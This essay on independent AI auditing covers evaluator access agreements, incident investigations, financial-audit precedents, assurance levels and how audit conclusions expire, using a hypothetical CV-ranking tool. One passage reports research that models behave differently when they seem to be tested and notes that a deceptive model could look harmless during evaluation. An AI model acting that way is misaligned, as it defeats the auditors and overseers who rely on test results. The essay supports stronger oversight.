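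Anthropic's terms are better for METR than OpenAI's were in August. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But METR's November assessment disclosed a much broader right to redact any non-public information. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each report rather than assume that the announced ones applied.

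Embedding evaluators in a company saves time after an incident, because they do not need to negotiate a visit, but it makes them less independent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. METR had itself disclosed those ties and its use of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

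The point about revocation is the most serious because it undermines Anthropic's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors also work alongside employees, but a bank cannot send them away for writing a critical report. A fixed term of, say, two years would give evaluators some protection if the company could end it early only for a stated breach of security. Six people would still be too few to follow everything a large company does.

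Changing who pays for assessments would help less. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. This could support more assessors and weaken the link between fees and favourable results. But METR already takes no fee and still worries about being invited back.

Embedded evaluators produce findings that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Where possible, an embedded team could publish its test methods so that evaluators elsewhere can run them on other models.

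### Compulsory investigation of serious incidents

After a serious incident, the company has the most to lose from an investigation, and under a voluntary system it can refuse one. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants governments to be able to send someone into a company to report on what happened and what needs to change. The bills before Congress would require companies to grant some forms of access.

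Such a law would have to define a serious incident carefully. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 is too narrow to have covered the Hugging Face incident. An investigative power based on the same definition would not have applied either.

Investigators with the legal power to compel access could choose their own questions, including those about safeguards and planned fixes that OpenAI's agreement left out, and would not need to worry about being invited back. But they could easily be slower. OpenAI gave METR access 16 days after the period under investigation ended, while the company's staff were still working out what had happened. A government investigator might spend longer than that arguing with the company's lawyers about whether the law applied, and would need an order requiring the company to preserve evidence in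 the meantime.

Staff may also be less candid with an official than with an invited researcher. US law reduces this problem for air accidents by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents could encourage engineers to talk, though the people harmed would have to prove their case from other evidence.

Government investigators also have conflicts of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every US institution now able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, which also buys AI from the same companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. An executive-branch investigator would have little incentive to look for hidden model behaviour that favoured the executive branch, and could classify the results. Leicht proposes giving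 a third-party organisation a permanent presence in the companies to do this work. Incidents could be handled the same way, with the government compelling access and an outside body choosing the questions and publishing the report.

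## What an auditor can conclude from incomplete or unreliable evidence

Even an investigator with legal powers cannot obtain a document that nobody wrote. Suppose the employer's auditor asks the vendor of the CV-ranking tool for its bias test of version 3.1, an older release, and receives nothing. The vendor may never have run the test, or it may have a report that it refuses to show. If a report does arrive, its figures may be false. Each case calls for a different response:

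| Problem | What the auditor should do | What she can report |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor never made the document | Produce the evidence herself, for example by testing a saved copy of version 3.1 | That the vendor did not test this release, and her own results |
| The vendor withholds it | Offer a safeguard that deals with the vendor's stated worry, then look for the same facts elsewhere | What she asked for, why the vendor refused, and which conclusions depend on it |
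| The document is false | Ask for an explanation, then recheck everything else from the same source | The false statement and the evidence against it |

An auditor who wrongly assumes that a report exists could spend weeks negotiating for it. Wrongly assuming that no report exists is worse, because a vendor could then hide a bad result by saying it never ran the test. Tests usually leave traces. For example, if the model developer billed the vendor for 4,000 queries on one evening just before the release, somebody probably ran the 4,000 test CVs through the tool.

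A document can be false because its figures are wrong or because it was backdated, and wrong figures may be an honest mistake. An engineer who typed 348 instead of 338 can correct the report and show the raw results, but a manager who changed the figure on purpose gives the auditor reason to doubt everything he signed. The auditor often cannot tell whether a wrong figure was deliberate, so she should report the discrepancy and say nothing about motive unless she can prove it.

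### Checking one claim in six ways

Suppose the vendor's website promises that the tool "treats men and women equally". The promise rests on the retest of version 3.3, in which the tool shortlisted 348 of 400 suitable women and 356 of 400 suitable men. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking of any such claim what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They don't match here, because the promise covers every employer's applicants and the vendor tested one set of CVs at one cut-off. The auditor can start with the narrower statement that the retest took place and gave the reported result.

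The report could be accurate about a version that nobody uses, so the auditor first asks the employer to submit some of the test CVs to the live tool through its ordinary account, and compares the scores with the vendor's. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she should also ask the employer to submit a few CVs several times to see how much the scores normally vary.

The test CVs need to look like real applications. Krywko reports that research in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless during it and behave differently in use. Mixing the test CVs with the employer's normal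 applications reduces this risk. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, wants to sample models unexpectedly. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen, so the auditor needs designed tests as well.

She can also rerun part of the reported test. Version 3.2 had shortlisted only 300 of the 400 suitable women, so a vendor faking the improvement would have had to alter 48 results. If she reran 20 of the women's CVs, chosen at random, she would have about a 7% chance of missing every altered result. With 50 CVs, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The vendor must hand over all the individual results before it learns which CVs she will choose.

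A rerun does not reveal tests that the vendor left out of the report, but the vendor's staff may mention them. The auditor should interview the engineer and the head of product separately and ask each for the largest difference between men and women they saw in any test of version 3.3. If one remembers a gap of seven points and the other a gap of two, a report may be missing. One of them may also have misremembered, so the auditor should look for the report before concluding anything.

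To check which version ranked real applicants, the auditor uses the employer's list of applications to pick log entries at random. If all 150 entries she picks show version 3.3, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the rankings came from another version. She could not draw this conclusion if the vendor had picked the entries.

Comparing public and private documents is quick and can be revealing. The vendor promises equality on its website, but its internal report gives a two-point difference with a standard error of 2.3 points. This shows how the vendor summarises inconvenient results, though it does not prove that the vendor lied. The auditor should read the vendor's other summaries with this in mind.

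An employee may know about a test that the vendor deleted. The auditor can give staff a way to contact her that the vendor cannot monitor, and the audit contract can prohibit retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties, which are payments to people who report violations. Money could attract false reports, and some informants have grudges, so a tip is a reason to look for evidence, not a finding.

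### How financial auditors treat missing evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to do when they cannot get evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries use, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Both sets of rules depend on whether a possible error is material, meaning large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

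Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor also judges whether the error is pervasive. An error is pervasive if it is not confined to specific items, if it affects a substantial part of the accounts, or if readers need the missing or wrong information to understand them. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version, has the same definition. The two judgements determine the opinion:

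| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for this error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not sound |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what is missing | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor gives no opinion |

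An auditor cannot give an adverse opinion merely because evidence is missing, even if the circumstances are suspicious. She has no reason to modify her opinion if she can get enough evidence in another way.

If managers restrict the audit after the auditor has accepted the job, and the restriction is likely to affect her opinion, she follows these steps:

1. She asks the managers to remove the restriction.
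2. If they refuse, she tells the people who oversee them, such as the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence.
3. If those fail and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, she gives a qualified opinion.
4. If the possible errors are pervasive, she withdraws where the law allows it and it is practicable. Otherwise she disclaims an opinion.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client has significantly restricted the audit. A scope limitation can also arise without wrongdoing. For example, an employer might lawfully delete its ranking logs after six months, as its retention policy allows, and leave its auditor without the evidence.

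The PCAOB also prohibits the wording "except for the above-mentioned limitation", because the exception has to concern what might be wrong with the accounts. Under this rule, an auditor in the recruitment case could write "except for any larger difference between men and women that the other tests may have found", but not "except that we did not see the other test reports". The permitted wording would also be more useful to the employer.

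According to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, New Zealand's version of the international standard, written statements from management are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. In the United States, PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* ("AI" here stands for auditing interpretation) explains that managers must state in writing that they have made all financial records available. If they refuse, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, and under PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017) she must consider whether she can still rely on their other statements.

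### Applying these rules to AI

The procedure for dealing with a restriction would work in an AI audit with few changes. The employer's auditor could ask the vendor's chief executive to sign a statement that the auditor has received every test report on version 3.3. An executive who knew a report was missing might refuse to sign, and one who signed anyway could not later blame a misunderstanding, although the signature would not prove that the statement was true.

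"Material" and "pervasive" are harder to apply. Accountants have a reporting framework to measure errors against, but an auditor of the CV-ranking tool could choose the vendor's three-point limit, the four-fifths rule or something else. Without a criterion, she cannot say whether a missing report matters. The two sides should agree on the criteria before she requests any documents, while neither knows which ones will be missing.

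The ban on piecemeal opinions fits AI audits less well. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts may not give a favorable opinion on individual items in them, because readers might take it as approval of the whole. An AI audit could mislead readers in the same way if the auditor reached no conclusion on discrimination but gave a favorable opinion on the tool's cybersecurity, and the vendor quoted only that opinion. But an AI audit often has no equivalent of the accounts as a whole, and the employer would still want to know that a particular test result was genuine. The auditor can reduce the risk of misleading readers by stating the most important unanswered question first.

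An auditor's threat to withdraw is weaker in AI than in financial auditing. A listed company needs audited accounts, so investors notice when its auditor leaves. An AI vendor could replace its auditor without telling anyone, unless the contract allowed the first auditor to announce that she had withdrawn. Finishing what she can and explaining what is missing will usually help readers more than withdrawing. The Digital Services Act requires platforms' auditors to do this.

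### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors tell readers how much confidence to place in a conclusion, typically by saying that the audit provides "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

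| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; a little non-public information about the system | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2: moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records and interviews | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
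| AAL-3: high | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain, and all the readiness dates after AAL-1 depended on investment. What an audit could find also varies by level:

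| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
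| AAL-3 | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover a deliberate lie. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements largely at face value, which would not count as an audit in some other industries. The proposal still recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

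Work since then has tested parts of the scheme. AVERI, which Brundage leads, took part in Google's trial of secure enclaves in August. The trial did not involve decision records or staff interviews, so it was far from a full AAL-2 audit. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an AVERI pilot as demonstrating one way to provide access as such access becomes a legal obligation. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI's pilots aim to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and the organization does not intend to carry out audits on a large scale.

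METR's agreements with AI companies show that real assessments can be hard to grade. At OpenAI, its team had some of the access typical of AAL-2 but spent only six days on site, less than even AAL-1 requires. An assessor could truthfully advertise the access and leave out the duration, so a report should state the level, the access and the duration.

Evaluators' independence has improved less than their access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) makes the stronger claim that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose.

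### Should a refusal count against the company?

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should assume that the missing evidence would be unfavourable. Otherwise a company with a bad test result could withhold it and be no worse off.

How much an auditor can infer from a refusal depends on why other vendors refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 vendors have biased tools. If 16 of those 20 refuse to show their tests, and 16 of the 80 vendors with fair tools also refuse because they fear leaks, half of the refusals come from vendors with biased tools. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the reports in the vendor's own office. If 12 of the 16 vendors with fair tools accept and none of the 16 with biased tools do, vendors with biased tools account for 16 of the 20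 remaining refusals, or 80%. An auditor should therefore offer a safeguard against leaks before she treats a refusal as suspicious.

Companies can object that some refusals are lawful and sincere, such as those based on export rules or legal privilege. Auditors can also ask for too much, and a small vendor might refuse because it has nobody to collect the documents. Brundage and colleagues accept that disputes need fair arbitration.

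The financial standards cited as precedent support a weaker version of the proposal. Under ISA 705, a restriction that managers impose on the audit may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. It can also prevent the auditor from giving a clean opinion, but it does not justify an adverse one. The same limit makes sense for AI. If the vendor refuses to show its other tests of version 3.3, the auditor should look harder for a fault and decline to confirm that the tool is fair, but she should not report a fault she has not found. The employer can still apply a stricter standard and buy another tool.

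### Is a weak audit worse than none?

The case against weak audits is that people trust them too much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A reader who sees only "independently audited" may not know about these limits. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues report that people often use results from GPQA, a respected test of scientific knowledge, to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason.

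Suppose again that 20 of 100 tools are biased. A weak audit catches six of them and passes the other 14, along with all 80 fair tools. About 15% of the tools that pass are biased, compared with 20% of all the tools, so a pass should reassure an employer only slightly.

The weak audit's effect depends on whether employers still run their own tests. If they would have run them without an audit and caught half the biased tools, ten would have stayed in use. If they skip the tests because of the clean reports, 14 stay in use, so the audit has made things worse. If they run the tests anyway and catch half of what the audit missed, only seven stay in use.

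Brundage and colleagues argue that even the lowest level of audit provides meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone. Auditors can find glaring faults in a few weeks, and if they waited to start until they could do AAL-3 audits, they might never learn how. This defence is sound as long as the report states clearly and precisely what the audit could have missed. If a short audit instead leads to a badge on the vendor's website, it may well be no better than having no audit.

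### Why conclusions expire

Even a strong audit describes a system at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The CV-ranking tool combines a model, a prompt containing the vendor's instructions, and filters that process CVs before or after the model sees them. A change to any of these could bring back the career-gap penalty:

- The model developer releases a new version that is better at inferring career gaps from phrases such as "returning to work".
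- The vendor shortens the prompt and deletes the instruction to ignore employment dates.
- The vendor adds a filter that removes incomplete CVs, and the filter treats a career gap as missing information.

The applicants can also change while the software stays the same, as when an employer starts to attract more parents returning to work.

Gomez and colleagues expect an auditor's conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, conclusions about surrounding controls such as logging and access to last longer, and conclusions about a company's governance to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be about three releases behind by the time of the next audit. Brundage and colleagues propose full governance reviews once or twice a year, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring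 of whatever changes fastest.

Findings about the past do not expire in this way. Version 3.2 shortlisted 300 of 400 suitable women in January 2028, and that remains true after any update. But after an update, the auditor can no longer assume that the current tool behaves like the one she tested. The vendor could rerun the 4,000 test CVs after every change, and the auditor could extend her conclusion to the new version if the results stayed within agreed limits. She would need to add new CVs from time to time, because otherwise the vendor might end up with a tool that does well only on the old ones.

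### A conclusion with limits

Suppose the auditor finished her work in September 2028. She confirmed the retest, but the vendor would not show her its other tests of version 3.3, even at its own office. Her conclusion could read:

> We cannot conclude whether version 3.3 of the tool shortlists suitable women at a rate within three percentage points of its rate for suitable men. We reran the vendor's test on all 800 suitable CVs and got the same result: the tool shortlisted 348 of 400 women and 356 of 400 men. With this many CVs, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2.5 points in women's favour to 6.5 points in men's. The vendor had also used the same CVs to find the fault it was correcting, so the tool may do worse on new ones. Citing legal privilege, the vendor refused to show us its other tests of this version, which may have found a larger difference. We did not examine how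 the employer's recruiters used the rankings. In a random sample of 150 rankings from March to August 2028, all were logged as version 3.3. Our findings apply to that version with the model, prompt, filters and cut-off in use on 29 September 2028. Nobody should rely on them for the current tool once any of these has changed, or after 31 March 2029.

In its marketing, the vendor would probably prefer to say "Independent auditors confirmed our test results", which is true but omits the main conclusion. The auditor's contract should therefore require the vendor to publish the whole text if it mentions the audit.
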